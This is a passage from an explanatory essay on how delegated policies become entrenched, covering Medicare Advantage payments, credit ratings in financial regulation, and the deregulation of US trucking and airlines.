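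Medicare then multiplies the payment by a risk score, which is 1 for a person of average health and higher for someone with more recorded illnesses. If the insurer records another chronic condition and the score rises to 1.1, the payment becomes $1,188. The increase is reasonable if the member will cost more to treat. But Medicare calibrates the scores on patients in traditional Medicare, whose doctors have less reason to record every diagnosis, so a longer list of illnesses may not mean a sicker patient.

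The rebate, which averages $2,660 per person in 2026, attracts members by paying for extras such as dental care, glasses and lower charges for treatment. Members in MedPAC's focus groups name these extras as their main reason for choosing a private plan, so the payment formula helps to fund what draws in the people who defend it.

### Withdrawal and rescue

The government expected to save money. A 1982 law set payments to insurers at 95 per cent of the expected cost in traditional Medicare, but the people who joined were healthier than average. According to Adrion's *Politics and Policymaking in Medicare Part C* (2019), Medicare spent 5.7 per cent more on each member than it would have otherwise. Insurers used the surplus to offer extras such as prescription drugs, which traditional Medicare did not then cover, and enrolment rose from 3.5 per cent of beneficiaries in 1990 to 13.5 per cent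 in 1997.

In 1997 Congress limited annual increases in payments to insurers and admitted new types of plan, expecting enrolment to keep growing. Instead, insurers cut benefits and left many counties. About two million people lost their plans between 1999 and 2003, as Campbell and Morgan recount in *Consequences of Medicare Advantage for Beneficiaries and Politics*. Enrolment fell from 18 to 13 per cent.

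Opponents of private plans could now have let the programme shrink by doing nothing. But Congress passed laws in 1999 and 2000, with support from both parties, that returned an estimated $20 billion to the insurers. Nancy-Ann DeParle, who ran Medicare at the time, thought the most important reason to save the private plans was that they had about seven million members (quoted in Kelly 2023, *Private Power in Public Programs*).

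In 2003 a Republican Congress and President George W. Bush sharply raised payments to private plans, renamed the programme Medicare Advantage and created a drug benefit that private insurers would deliver. By 2008 Medicare Advantage plans had 9.7 million members.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 cut payments to Medicare Advantage plans by an estimated $132 billion over ten years, partly to fund coverage for the uninsured. It also promised bonuses to plans with high quality ratings. Before the bonuses began, Barack Obama's administration replaced them with a more generous trial that also paid plans with middling ratings. Kelly estimates that the trial returned $8.3 billion to insurers over three years, while Adrion estimates $10.9 billion. The largest share arrived in 2012, when Obama was seeking re-election. Enrolment rose throughout the cuts, but nobody knows how many insurers would have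 left without the bonuses.

| Year | Share in private plans | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 3.5% | Eight years after the 1982 law |
| 1997 | 13.5% | Congress limits payments |
| 1999 | 18% | Peak before enrolment fell |
| 2003 | 13% | Congress raises payments |
| 2008 | Just over 20% | Five years of higher payments |
| 2011 | 26% | The year after Congress cut payments |
| 2015 | 32% | The bonus trial has ended |
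| 2023 | 52% | First year above half |
| 2026 | 55% | Growth has slowed |

The figures up to 2008 come from Adrion and are percentages of all Medicare beneficiaries. The later figures, from MedPAC's data book (2026), are somewhat higher because they are percentages of only those eligible to join a private plan. HME News' *Growth in Medicare Advantage enrollment slows down* (2026) reports that membership grew by 3 per cent in the latest year, compared with an average of 9 per cent a year from 2007 to 2024.

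### The yearly dispute over payments

Early each year the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, proposes payment rates for the following year, and insurers have several weeks to object. For 2014 the agency proposed a cut of 2.2 per cent and settled on a rise of 3.3 per cent. For 2015 it proposed a cut of 1.9 per cent and, after 40 senators from both parties protested, granted a rise of 0.4 per cent. Campbell and Morgan show that the final figure was higher than the proposal in five of the six years from 2020 to 2025. In 2023 the industry ran television advertisements in which pensioners at a bowling alley complained about cuts, and 61 senators wrote to the agency. The agency, which had proposed an increase of 1 per cent, granted 3.3 per cent.

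Lobbying accounts for at most part of the gap between the proposed and final payment increases, because the agency also updates its forecasts of medical costs before deciding. In 2024 it kept to its original figure despite the industry's protests. But in April 2025 the Trump administration set an average increase of 5.06 per cent for 2026, after the outgoing Biden administration had proposed 2.23 per cent.

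The next dispute began early in 2026, when the insurers' main lobbying group, AHIP (2026), warned that the rates proposed for 2027 could lead to lost coverage and reduced benefits when members renewed in October. In April the agency restored an older bonus system that would pay insurers over $18 billion more in a decade (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *CMS finalizes Medicare Advantage star ratings overhaul*). In November it proposed to cut bonus payments by $100 billion, and Pifer Parduhn (2026, *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay*) expects insurers to sue.

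Arnold Ventures' *Medicare Advantage in 2026* (2026) records a rise of 1.1 million in enrolment for 2026, although insurers had projected a fall. Some insurers closed plans, but KFF's *Most Medicare Beneficiaries Affected by Plan Terminations in 2025* found that 98.9 per cent of the members affected could choose another Medicare Advantage plan. For 2027, *CMS Projects 16.5% Drop in 2027 Medicare Advantage Premiums* (Steinzor, 2026) reports that the number of plans will barely change and the average monthly premium will fall from $14.37 to $12. These averages can hide narrower networks and thinner benefits, but the recent disruption doesn't resemble the withdrawals of the late 1990s.

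### What the programme costs above traditional Medicare

MedPAC estimates that Medicare will spend 14 per cent more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare. The difference comes to $76 billion. MedPAC calculates it in three steps:

- It compares payments to insurers with traditional Medicare's spending, after adjusting for risk scores and county. On this basis, the insurers receive about 99 per cent of what traditional Medicare would spend, or $3 billion less.
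- It adds $57 billion for favourable selection. People who join private plans tend to cost less than their risk scores predict, even before an insurer does anything to manage their care.
- It adds $22 billion for more intensive coding of diagnoses. Members' risk scores are about 10 per cent higher than they would be in traditional Medicare. CMS reduces them by 5.9 per cent, the minimum the law requires, which leaves them about 4 per cent too high.

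A year earlier, MedPAC had projected a 20 per cent excess for 2025. It attributes the lower figure for 2026 mainly to a new method of calculating risk scores, which the government phased in between 2024 and 2026, and to newer data showing slower growth in the scores.

The industry disputes the estimate. *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* (Becker's Payer Issues, 2026) quotes a statement that the estimate is inaccurate and ignores "the superior value of the program to beneficiaries and taxpayers". The Better Medicare Alliance, an insurer-funded advocacy group, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that challenges MedPAC's treatment of coding. *Before You Read MedPAC's March Report* (Buck, 2026) uses that analysis to argue that MedPAC's figures are only estimates.

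The coding dispute affects the smaller part of the total. If coding added nothing, the excess would still be $54 billion, or about 10 per cent. MedPAC also checked whether its adjustments were plausible. With them, the insurers' bids imply that private plans reduce members' medical spending by 18 per cent, rather than 28 per cent. The lower figure is much closer to the 12 to 16 per cent that three recent studies found.

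The argument about value is stronger, because the government cannot tell whether the extra benefits are worth their price. Much of the $76 billion pays for benefits that members want, so it isn't a measure of profit or waste. But insurers spent roughly $24 billion in 2023 on services that Medicare does not cover, and the government lacks the data to say how much members used them.

### Voters, insurers and parties

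Party ideology explains the direction of several major laws. In 2003, Republicans accepted an expensive drug benefit that expanded the welfare state through private companies, as Morgan explained in the Wilson Center's *The Politics of Medicare*. Democrats reduced payments to some private plans in 2008, when Congress overrode Bush's veto, and cut them again in 2010. But ideology does not explain why a Democratic administration then softened its own cuts, or why Republicans blocked a market reform their party had long favoured.

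That reform was competitive pricing, in which insurers' bids, rather than government-set rates, would determine what Medicare paid. In 1996 officials planned a trial in Baltimore. Insurers feared that competition would lower their income, and warned that pensioners would face higher premiums and lose benefits. Maryland's members of Congress objected, and the officials cancelled the trial. Their next attempt, in Denver, ended after a court injunction and an amendment from a Republican senator. Congress then ordered at least four trials in its 1997 law. When an expert committee chose Phoenix and Kansas City, the local congressional delegations stopped those trials too. Republican senators from Missouri and Kansas were among the opponents.

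Kelly argues that insurers in these cases had a kind of power distinct from lobbying. An insurer can hurt voters through ordinary business decisions, such as raising premiums or closing a plan, and politicians who fear the blame may give in before anyone lobbies them. If he is right, insurers should have the most influence where they can disrupt coverage for the most members. The objections came from the places chosen for the trials, which fits his argument but would also fit a lobbying campaign aimed at local politicians. Kelly acknowledges that the two kinds of power are often hard to tell apart in the historical record.

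Campbell and Morgan report that health service companies and managed care insurers increased their spending on lobbying from $20 million in 1998 to $129 million in 2023, although these totals cover much more than Medicare Advantage.

Members influence the programme less directly. In the survey for their 2011 book, Morgan and Campbell found that people in private plans did not become more favourable to market reforms, and that satisfactory coverage made older people less politically active on the issue. Members seem to defend the programme mainly when somebody threatens their own coverage, much as support for the Affordable Care Act rose when repeal became likely. Insurers make such threats visible and traceable through advertisements that tell pensioners whom to call.

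Morgan and Campbell originally took the 2010 payment cuts as a sign that insurers had lost influence along with the Republicans. Kelly replies that enrolment was often lowest in Republican states, so insurers' power to disrupt coverage did not depend on that party. He adds that the same law brought insurers millions of subsidised customers outside Medicare. In a later review, Campbell and Morgan moved closer to Kelly's view, concluding that the most important source of entrenchment was the government's growing dependence on private plans to serve older voters. No study has isolated the three influences, but the sequence of events suggests that ideology often decided whether a government tried to cut payments, while fear of disrupting members' coverage limited how far it went.

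That limit has moved. The excess in payments over traditional Medicare fell from 21 per cent in 2023 to a projected 14 per cent in 2026, even though more than half of eligible beneficiaries were by then in private plans. Insurers responded by bidding lower and kept the average rebate at a record $222 a month. Medicare Advantage looks entrenched, but the amount the government pays for it is still negotiable.

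Self-undermining feedback has also been weak. Higher payments to insurers add about $175 a year to each beneficiary's Medicare premium, including the premiums of people in traditional Medicare, who get none of the extra benefits. Few of them are likely to notice the increase, let alone trace it to a payment formula. Refusals to approve treatment cause more anger. Campbell and Morgan report that insurers refused 7.4 per cent of requests for advance approval in 2022, and that patients appealed against only a tenth of the refusals, although more than 80 per cent of appeals succeeded. Senators have investigated these refusals, and CMS has tightened its rules on what insurers must cover, but neither has tried to end the delegation.

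### How long the constituency took to form

An individual member can become dependent on Medicare Advantage within a year. Many people in traditional Medicare buy a private policy, known as Medigap, to cover charges that Medicare leaves them to pay. Someone who joins Medicare Advantage often has only the first 12 months to switch back and still buy Medigap on protected terms. After that, Medigap insurers may refuse them or charge more because of an existing illness. A member who falls ill in the fifth year may therefore want to leave but be unable to afford it. If Congress ended the private plans, it would have to deal with this problem for millions of people at once.

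The political constituency took longer to form and grew unevenly. In the first decade after the 1982 law, enrolment stayed below 5 per cent. It more than tripled between 1993 and 1999, without any major new law to prompt the growth. Kelly's *Boutique to Booming* (2016) treats this as a puzzle, because scholars had long regarded Medicare as a programme that hardly changed. In Maryland, membership rose from 978 in 1994 to more than 34,000 in September 1996, the month officials cancelled the Baltimore trial. Congress rescued the insurers when they covered fewer than one in five beneficiaries nationally, more than two decades before they covered half.

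Insurers came to depend on the programme later than their members did. In the late 1990s many could leave Medicare when it stopped paying well. By 2014, according to Adrion, Medicare provided a quarter of UnitedHealth's profits and as much as two-thirds of Humana's. In 2023 Humana announced that it would stop selling health insurance to employers and concentrate on Medicare Advantage. An insurer that depends this heavily on the programme has more reason to fight a cut in payments, but would find it harder to carry out a threat to leave.

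## Credit ratings written into financial regulation

Removing credit ratings from financial regulation was slow, even though few people outside finance would notice the change, unlike an end to Medicare Advantage, which millions of pensioners would notice. Congress told federal agencies in 2010 to take ratings out of their rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, needed almost thirteen years to finish.

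A credit rating is a private company's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. On S&P's scale, the safest bonds are rated AAA, and those rated BBB− or higher are "investment grade". Moody's and Fitch, the other two large agencies, have similar scales. The borrower usually pays for the rating. Regulators became interested in ratings because they needed a way to tell risky bonds from safe ones. They want banks, brokers and insurers to hold more capital (money of their own that can absorb losses) against the risky ones.

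Regulators delegated the judgement of credit risk to rating agencies without keeping any control over how the agencies make it. The law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of a rating or the methods behind it, as the SEC (2025) notes in its annual staff report on the agencies. A regulator that distrusts the ratings can only stop using them.

### From the bank rules of the 1930s to the capital rule of 1975

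In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, ruled that they could value bonds rated BBB or better at their purchase price but had to write down part of the value of anything lower. In February 1936 the Comptroller barred banks from buying "speculative" bonds, as defined by "recognized rating manuals". More than 1,000 of about 2,000 publicly traded bonds failed the test, according to Partnoy's *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999). The Missouri Bankers Association protested that handing this judgement to private agencies was "unprecedented in our history". The Comptroller replied in May that he had no intention of delegating the banks' responsibility to the rating services. Nevertheless, issuers now had a reason to get a rating before selling their bonds, whereas the agencies had previously rated bonds only after their sale.

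Little changed for the next four decades. In 1975 the SEC wrote ratings into its net capital rule, which is meant to ensure that broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for themselves and for clients) can promptly pay what they owe. The rule counted only ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), SEC staff decided that S&P, Moody's and Fitch qualified because their ratings were used nationally.

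Suppose a broker-dealer owns bonds with a market value of $100 million, owes $80 million and must keep at least $6 million of net capital. The rule makes the firm subtract a percentage of the bonds' value, known as a haircut, before counting them. In this example, the haircut is 7 per cent for investment-grade bonds and 15 per cent for the rest (all these figures are invented). While the bonds are rated BBB−, the firm counts them as $93 million, which leaves net capital of $13 million. If the agencies lower the rating by one step to BB+, the firm counts the same bonds as $85 million, and its net capital falls to $5 million, $1 million below the minimum. It must then raise money or sell bonds, even if their market price has not changed.

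Once the SEC had a list of recognised agencies, other rule-makers could refer to it. Ratings came to determine what money market funds and savings banks could buy, and which companies could sell bonds with a shorter registration form. By 1999 Partnoy had found more than 1,000 citations of the recognised agencies in materials on securities regulation alone. New agencies rarely got onto the list, and after several mergers only three were left at the end of 2000. The economist Lawrence White told a Senate committee that regulators had given the agencies' judgements "the force of law". White (2009) also blamed the SEC's list for keeping competitors out.

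### A source of information or a licence

Partnoy, a law professor, argued that these rules changed what the agencies were selling. He imagines a company that certifies meat. Buyers pay attention to its grades only while they are accurate, so it has to protect its reputation. Then the government rules that shops may sell only meat that an approved certifier has graded A. Sellers now need the grade whether or not it is informative, and the certifier can be careless without losing business as long as it keeps its official approval. In his view, a good credit rating similarly became a "regulatory license", worth paying for because it lowered the cost of complying with the rules.

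The older view is that agencies prosper because investors trust them. Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, calls this the "reputational capital" view. Its defenders point out that lower-rated bonds default more often. In a classic study covering 1900 to 1943, about 10 per cent of the bonds in Moody's top category defaulted, against more than 40 per cent in a category just below investment grade. Partnoy accepts the correlation but doubts that it is very useful. Agencies often downgrade a borrower after the bad news is public, when investors are already demanding a higher interest rate. He proposed that regulators use the credit spread, a market measure of the extra interest a bond pays over a safe government bond.

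The effect of these rules on borrowing costs could be tested after the SEC recognised a fourth agency, the Canadian firm DBRS, in February 2003. DBRS had already been publishing ratings, so recognition changed their legal uses but not the information they gave investors about borrowers. Kisgen and Strahan (2009), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, found that bond yields then moved towards the DBRS rating. If that rating was one step better than the other agencies' ratings, the firm's borrowing cost fell by 0.39 percentage points, or $390,000 a year on a $100 million bond. The effect came mainly from DBRS ratings that were better than the others, and was larger close to the investment-grade line, where the rules made most difference. If investors had instead been treating recognition as a sign that DBRS was reliable, its worse ratings should have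 mattered as much as its better ones.

Behr, Kisgen and Taillard found that firms with the same Moody's rating were more likely to default or be downgraded if Moody's had assigned the rating after the 1975 rule. This fits Partnoy's prediction of careless certifiers, though it is hard to separate the rule's effect from other changes in the 1970s.

The licence was therefore real and had a measurable price, but ratings may still have been useful in other ways. Partnoy asks whether a rating tells investors anything new, but a regulator can make good use of old information if it comes in a form that makes thousands of bonds comparable. If ratings were valuable only as a licence, and not also as a way to compare bonds, demand for them should have collapsed once regulators took them out of the rules.

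### Taking ratings out of American rules

The agencies' worst failure came with securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with poor credit. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. A 2001 rule gave American banks good reason to hold such securities. It required $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary mortgages on a bank's books, but only $1.60 for every $100 of top-rated securities backed by the same kind of loan. SEC commissioner Jaime Lizárraga (2023) recalled that federal rules had in some cases required the use of ratings that turned out to be highly misleading.

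In section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, Congress gave every federal agency a year to review its rules. Each agency then had to remove all references to credit ratings and, with no alternative suggested by Congress, substitute whatever standard of creditworthiness it thought appropriate.

| Rule | What the rating decided | What replaced it | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short registration form | Which bond issuers could use it | Mainly how much the issuer had already sold or had outstanding | 2011 |
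| Bank investments | Which bonds a national bank could buy | The bank's own finding that default is unlikely | 2012 |
| Bank capital | Capital held against securitised loans and some other assets | Formulas, fixed percentages and country scores | 2013 |
| Broker-dealers' net capital | The size of the haircut | The firm's own finding that credit risk is minimal | 2013 |
| Money market funds | Which short-term debt a fund could buy | The fund's own finding that credit risk is minimal | 2015 |
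| Regulation M | Which new issues were exempt from trading limits | A model of the chance of default | 2023 |

The last of these shows how long even a minor reference could survive. Regulation M stops banks that are selling a new security from buying it at the same time to push up its price. In 1983 the SEC exempted investment-grade bonds from the regulation's predecessor because such bonds are largely interchangeable, which makes their prices hard to manipulate. The SEC removed the reference only on its third attempt in 15 years (Davis Polk, *SEC removes references to credit ratings from Regulation M*, 2023). A new bond now qualifies if the issuer's chance of default over the next year, as estimated by a statistical model, is below 0.055 per cent. For asset-backed securities, the exemption depends on the type of registration. Commissioner Hester Peirce supported the change as reasonable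 "on the whole" but still had questions about alternatives that commenters had preferred (*Statement on Final Rule to Implement Section 939A(b) of the Dodd-Frank Act*, 2023).

Most of the substitutes leave the regulated firm to judge creditworthiness. The Office of Financial Research, a unit of the US Treasury, found that the most common method was to define creditworthiness and have firms show that their securities meet the definition. Firms may still use credit ratings for this if they can justify it, according to JD Supra's summary. A small bank with no analysts of its own will probably look up the rating and write a paragraph justifying its use.

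Partnoy judged in 2017 that the reform had failed, because regulated firms continued to rely mechanically on ratings and many references to ratings remained. He called this "regulatory stickiness". The SEC has since finished removing the references from its own rules, but firms still rely mechanically on ratings.

### Why removal took so long

Hardly anybody campaigned to keep ratings in the rules. An interviewee in GlobalCapital's *Can Dominion Make A Difference?* said nobody was going to picket the White House over a shortage of recognised agencies. Even the agencies were ambivalent. Thomas McGuire, a Moody's executive, told an SEC conference in 1995 that the use of ratings in regulation was a "chronic sickness" in the business. Partnoy found this odd because Moody's profited from the rules, and he suspected that the firm expected to do well without them and feared closer regulation.

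The rules themselves had given the agencies one powerful form of leverage. The SEC had long exempted recognised agencies from liability as experts when an issuer quoted their ratings in a prospectus. Dodd-Frank abolished the exemption, and in July 2010 the agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. But another SEC rule required issuers of asset-backed securities, such as bundles of car loans, to disclose any ratings on which a sale depended. These issuers could neither include the ratings nor leave them out, so new sales stopped. The day after the president signed the Act, SEC staff told Ford's finance company that they would not enforce the disclosure rule, and they later extended this promise indefinitely. Partnoy calls this decision an end-run around Congress. Within days, the agencies had got their way through an ordinary business decision, like the insurers who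 could close health plans.

That episode concerned liability, whereas the years of delay over section 939A came mainly from the difficulty of finding a substitute for ratings. When the bank regulators asked for ideas in August 2010, they wanted a measure that different banks would apply in the same way to the same bond, that supervisors could check, that responded quickly to changes in risk, that was hard to manipulate and that small banks could afford. Ratings met several of these conditions badly, but they cost the bank nothing because the borrower had already paid for them.

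Many bonds trade too rarely to have a reliable credit spread, the measure Partnoy proposed in place of ratings. Spreads also rise together in a panic. In October 1998, after the near-collapse of a large hedge fund, the prices of most bonds fell steeply while most ratings stayed the same. Partnoy cited this as a failure of the ratings. But if capital rules had been based on spreads that month, firms across the market would have had to raise money or sell bonds at once, and their sales would have pushed prices down further.

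The search for alternatives also held up other reforms. In January 2011 the bank regulators proposed new capital rules for trading, agreed internationally after the crisis, but had to omit the parts that relied on ratings. They finished the rules in June 2012. For loans to companies, the standard American rules require the same capital whether the borrower is financially strong or weak. For the debt of foreign governments, regulators replaced ratings with another outside score, the risk classifications published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

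### The European Union and the Basel rules

The Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors agree common standards for bank capital, kept ratings but tried to make banks less dependent on them. Under its 2017 standard, a bank using the simpler of the two main methods multiplies a loan by a risk weight and holds at least 8 per cent of the result as capital. The weight is 20 per cent for a company rated AA, 75 per cent for BBB and 100 per cent for BB. The bank must therefore hold at least 1.6 million of capital against a loan of 100 million to the AA company, and 8 million against the same loan to the BB company. In the United States, where section 939A rules out such a scale, the standard rules require 8 million for both. The Basel standard also requires banks to make their own assessment of the borrower, which can raise but not lower the weight set by the rating.

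The European Union set a goal similar to that of Congress, but made it conditional on suitable alternatives to ratings. Under a 2013 regulation, banks, insurers and funds were not to rely "solely or mechanistically" on ratings, and all regulatory references to ratings were to be deleted from EU law by 2020 if such alternatives existed. In 2016 the European Commission concluded that nothing could entirely replace ratings. The references stayed, and the EU's version of the new Basel rules, in force since January 2025, still uses ratings.

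Neither the United States nor Europe has found a good solution. The American rules don't use ratings, but they require a bank to hold the same capital whether it lends to a safe company or a risky one. The European rules distinguish between the two, but they still depend on the agencies whose mistakes prompted the reform.

### Private contracts that name the agencies

Investors who were free to ignore ratings did not lose interest in them after 2010, which suggests that ratings were valuable as more than a regulatory licence. In *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets*, Baghai, Becker and Pitschner (2024) searched the published investment rules of thousands of bond funds, excluding money market funds because regulation had dictated part of what those could hold. The share of funds whose rules refer to ratings rose from 90 per cent in 2010 to 94 per cent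 in 2020 in the United States, and from 47 per cent in 2012 to 66 per cent in 2021 in Europe.

These figures include funds that merely promise to buy "investment grade" or "high yield" bonds. Across the American sample, 60 per cent referred directly to an agency or a letter grade, and 31 per cent named at least one of the big three. Funds that called themselves investment-grade did hold 96 per cent of their corporate bonds in that category. A fund that strays from its stated rules can also be sued, and the broker Schwab paid $119 million to settle one such case.

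Baghai and colleagues offer three explanations, which may all be true. Ratings of ordinary corporate and municipal bonds had not failed as badly as those of mortgage securities. Funds competing for customers may have had to promise more. Ratings may also be a convention that each fund follows because the others do, which is an example of the coordination effect in Arthur's list. They can't determine how much each explanation contributes, but all three would keep ratings in use without help from regulators.

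A contract that names particular rating agencies also protects them from competitors. The SEC reports that investment guidelines commonly name agencies, and that some bond indices admit only bonds rated by specified ones. Funds that track such an index have to buy the bonds in it, so issuers pay for the ratings that will get their bonds included. Open Banker, a newsletter that favours reform, points out that CalPERS, the largest American public pension fund, accepts only S&P, Moody's and Fitch ratings in several of its investment programmes. Congress could order federal agencies to rewrite their rules, but nobody can order thousands of pension trustees, fund managers and index providers to change their documents at once.

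The agencies' market shares reflect this. At the end of 2023 there were ten recognised agencies, but the big three still accounted for 94 per cent of all their outstanding ratings, down from 98.8 per cent in 2007. This figure exaggerates the big three's dominance, because about three-quarters of all ratings are of government bonds, and S&P and Moody's issue most of those. Excluding government bonds, the big three's share is about 79 per cent. Smaller agencies have done best in some newer or less traditional products, where fewer old contracts stand in their way. In recent years KBRA, founded after the crisis, has rated most of the American securities backed by the revenue of whole businesses.

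### Insurance, where ratings still set capital

Section 939A binds only federal agencies, not the states, which regulate insurance in the United States. Through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the states still use ratings from recognised rating agencies to set how much capital an insurer must hold against most of its bonds.

The association has shown that it can drop ratings quickly. It stopped using them for securities backed by home loans in 2009 and for those backed by commercial property a year later, and hired the investment firms PIMCO and BlackRock to estimate the likely losses instead. Insurers had supported the change because downgrades were about to raise their capital requirements steeply. Bo Becker and Marcus Opp found in 2013 that the new method required far less capital than ratings would have. The users of ratings therefore gave them up willingly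 when offered a substitute that was ready to use and cheaper for them.

Insurers' dependence on ratings has grown, along with lending by investment funds rather than banks. Such loans often carry a private rating, which the agency shows only to the borrower and chosen investors. According to the SEC, insurers' use of private ratings has increased considerably. Small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80 per cent of the private ratings on insurers' investments, and most come from two firms, KBRA and Egan-Jones. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that ratings of private loans might be systematically inflated. The NAIC had already adopted a procedure, due to start in 2026, that lets its staff challenge a rating they consider unreasonable.

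Egan-Jones also wanted to resume rating government debt and asset-backed securities, which the SEC had banned it from doing more than a decade earlier. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reported in March that the SEC doubted whether the firm had the money and management "to consistently produce credit ratings with integrity". After the SEC's decision in August, Egan-Jones announced a further "path to registration" and said the NAIC still recognised it. Its ratings can therefore continue to determine how much capital an insurer must hold.

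## Trucking and airline regulation: entrenched arrangements that were abolished

Credit ratings had few defenders, but trucking firms, airlines and their unions campaigned hard to keep federal limits on competition. The government still removed most of those limits between 1975 and 1980.

During the Depression, Congress had delegated the power to set those limits. The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 let the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which already regulated the railways, decide who could carry goods between states and approve what they charged. A 1938 law created similar controls for airlines, and the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) soon took them over. Airlines needed the board's permission to fly a new route between states or change a fare. Over the next forty years, no new company joined the large "trunk" airlines that flew the main routes.

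### Licences that firms could sell and borrow against

A trucking licence, known as an operating right, specified the goods a firm could carry and the routes it could use. Firms already in business in 1935 could claim one, but according to the Cato Institute, the ICC granted fewer than a third of some 89,000 claims. Newcomers had to prove that the public needed their service, and existing truckers could object.

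The ICC cited its approval of over 80 per cent of applications as evidence that licences were easy to get. Kafoglis replied in *A Paradox of Regulated Trucking* that most approvals covered narrow services that took no business from anyone, such as hauling for a single new factory. A firm that wanted to compete directly usually had to buy a licence from another trucker. The industry's trade association estimated in 1974 that licences sold for 15 to 20 per cent of the yearly revenue they produced.

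Kafoglis examined 43 licences that firms sold between 1967 and 1971 with no other assets attached. The sellers had paid $776,800 for them and received $3.84 million after holding them for ten years on average, a gain of about 17 per cent a year. Kafoglis admitted that the sample was small and covered only licences that somebody had sold. Kamerschen and Paul (1978), in *The Value of Operating Rights in Regulated Trucking*, thought Kafoglis's conclusions were stronger than the evidence. Some buyers were also paying to escape the ICC's inefficiencies. Rentar Industries, which carried meat east from Colorado, could not get permission to carry goods on the way back, so in 1962 it bought a bankrupt firm's licence for $213,000. But even that licence had a price only because the ICC would not give Rentar the same permission for free.

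Firms listed licences in their accounts at the price they had last paid, which could be far below the market price. Associated Transport listed its licences at $976,000 and sold them at auction in 1976 for $20.6 million. Banks knew about this unrecorded value. In testimony printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *1981-82 Miscellaneous Tax Bills V* (1981), the First National Bank of Boston said it had lent truckers up to three times their net worth excluding licences, because it could rely on the licences' value if a borrower failed.

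### The transitional gains trap

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975) that such a market makes a restriction hard to remove even after it stops making anyone unusually rich. In his account, the people in an industry when a restriction begins receive a windfall. The price of entry then rises to match the expected extra profit, so later entrants earn no more than they would elsewhere, but they would still lose heavily if the restriction ended.

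Suppose a trucking firm owns trucks and depots worth $1 million, and investors expect a return of 10 per cent. In an open market the firm would earn $100,000 a year. Limits on entry let it charge more and earn $150,000. A buyer who expects the extra $50,000 to continue indefinitely will pay $500,000 for the licence, because $500,000 invested elsewhere at 10 per cent would also earn $50,000 a year.

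| | Original holder | Later buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Price of trucks and depots | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Price of licence | Nothing | $500,000 |
| Yearly return with limits on entry | $150,000, or 15% | $150,000, or 10% |
| Yearly return with open entry | $100,000, or 10% | $100,000, or 6.7% |

The buyer of a licence has paid in advance for all the extra profit it brings. If Congress opens the market, the licence becomes worthless and the buyer loses a third of the money invested. The original holder, who received the licence free and may have retired on the proceeds from its sale, keeps the windfall.

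The licence was worth $500,000 only because customers would have gone on paying higher charges, so they gain what its owner loses. The country as a whole therefore does not lose $500,000, which makes this kind of switching cost different from the cost of new border checks after Brexit. Customers gain more if trucks also stop taking roundabout routes and driving home empty, so in principle they could compensate licence holders in full and still be better off. But each customer gains too little to organise, while each licence holder may lose a life's savings.

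Kay (2004) used the same reasoning in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis* to conclude that New York could not deregulate its taxis, because doing so would wipe out the savings of drivers who had bought their permits. He called the harm done by restrictive licensing "irreversible". But Congress had already made thousands of valuable trucking licences almost worthless, and New York's taxi permits later lost most of their value after Uber and similar companies entered the market without needing them.

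### How the reformers won

According to the Cato Institute's *What Makes Reform Happen*, a pure interest-group theory predicts that reform is least likely where a policy has departed furthest from the public interest, because every regulation creates a constituency that depends on it. The opposite happened in airlines, trucking and telecommunications. In *The Politics of Deregulation*, Derthick and Quirk (1985) give much of the credit to ideas and to the officials who took them up.

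Economists had been preparing the case against airline regulation for decades. Lucile Keyes criticised the limits on entry in 1949. In 1965 the law professor Michael Levine showed that fares on flights within California, which the CAB did not control, were about half those on interstate flights of similar length. By the mid-1970s inflation was high, and politicians needed a way to respond. Derthick and Quirk, in a passage quoted by the Hoover Institution, write that politicians draw on existing proposals at such moments because "events occur too fast and ideas mature too slowly".

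Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the airlines in 1975. Stephen Breyer, a law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, organised them so that economists and consumer advocates spoke alongside airline executives. Only the airlines and their regulator defended the existing system. In *Air Transportation Deregulation*, Bailey credits the hearings with making an obscure subject visible. The hearings also made high fares traceable, in Arnold's terms, to a government agency.

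Some of the regulators themselves doubted the controls. J. Michael Roach, a CAB lawyer, once had to write the board's reasons for awarding a route after being told only which airline had won. Roach invented the reasons, and the board did not change a word. In July 1975 a CAB staff study recommended ending controls on routes and fares within three to five years. President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to lead the board in 1977, and Kahn began to loosen the controls before Congress changed the law.

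The airlines were also divided. United, the largest, endorsed deregulation in 1975, complaining that it had received almost no new routes in eight years. The others had less to defend than their high fares suggested. George Douglas and James Miller had found in 1974 that airlines, unable to compete on price, competed by flying more often with emptier planes, which used up much of the extra profit. Airline workers probably gained more from regulation than shareholders did, but the pilots' union had no full-time lobbyist. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. It phased out controls on domestic routes and fares, and closed the CAB at the end of 1984.

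Trucking was harder to deregulate than the airlines. The industry had over 17,000 regulated firms and a trade association in every state, and licences made up more than half of some firms' assets. It did not split as the airlines had. But the ICC began to approve more applications in 1975, and in October 1979 it adopted a general policy of easing entry.

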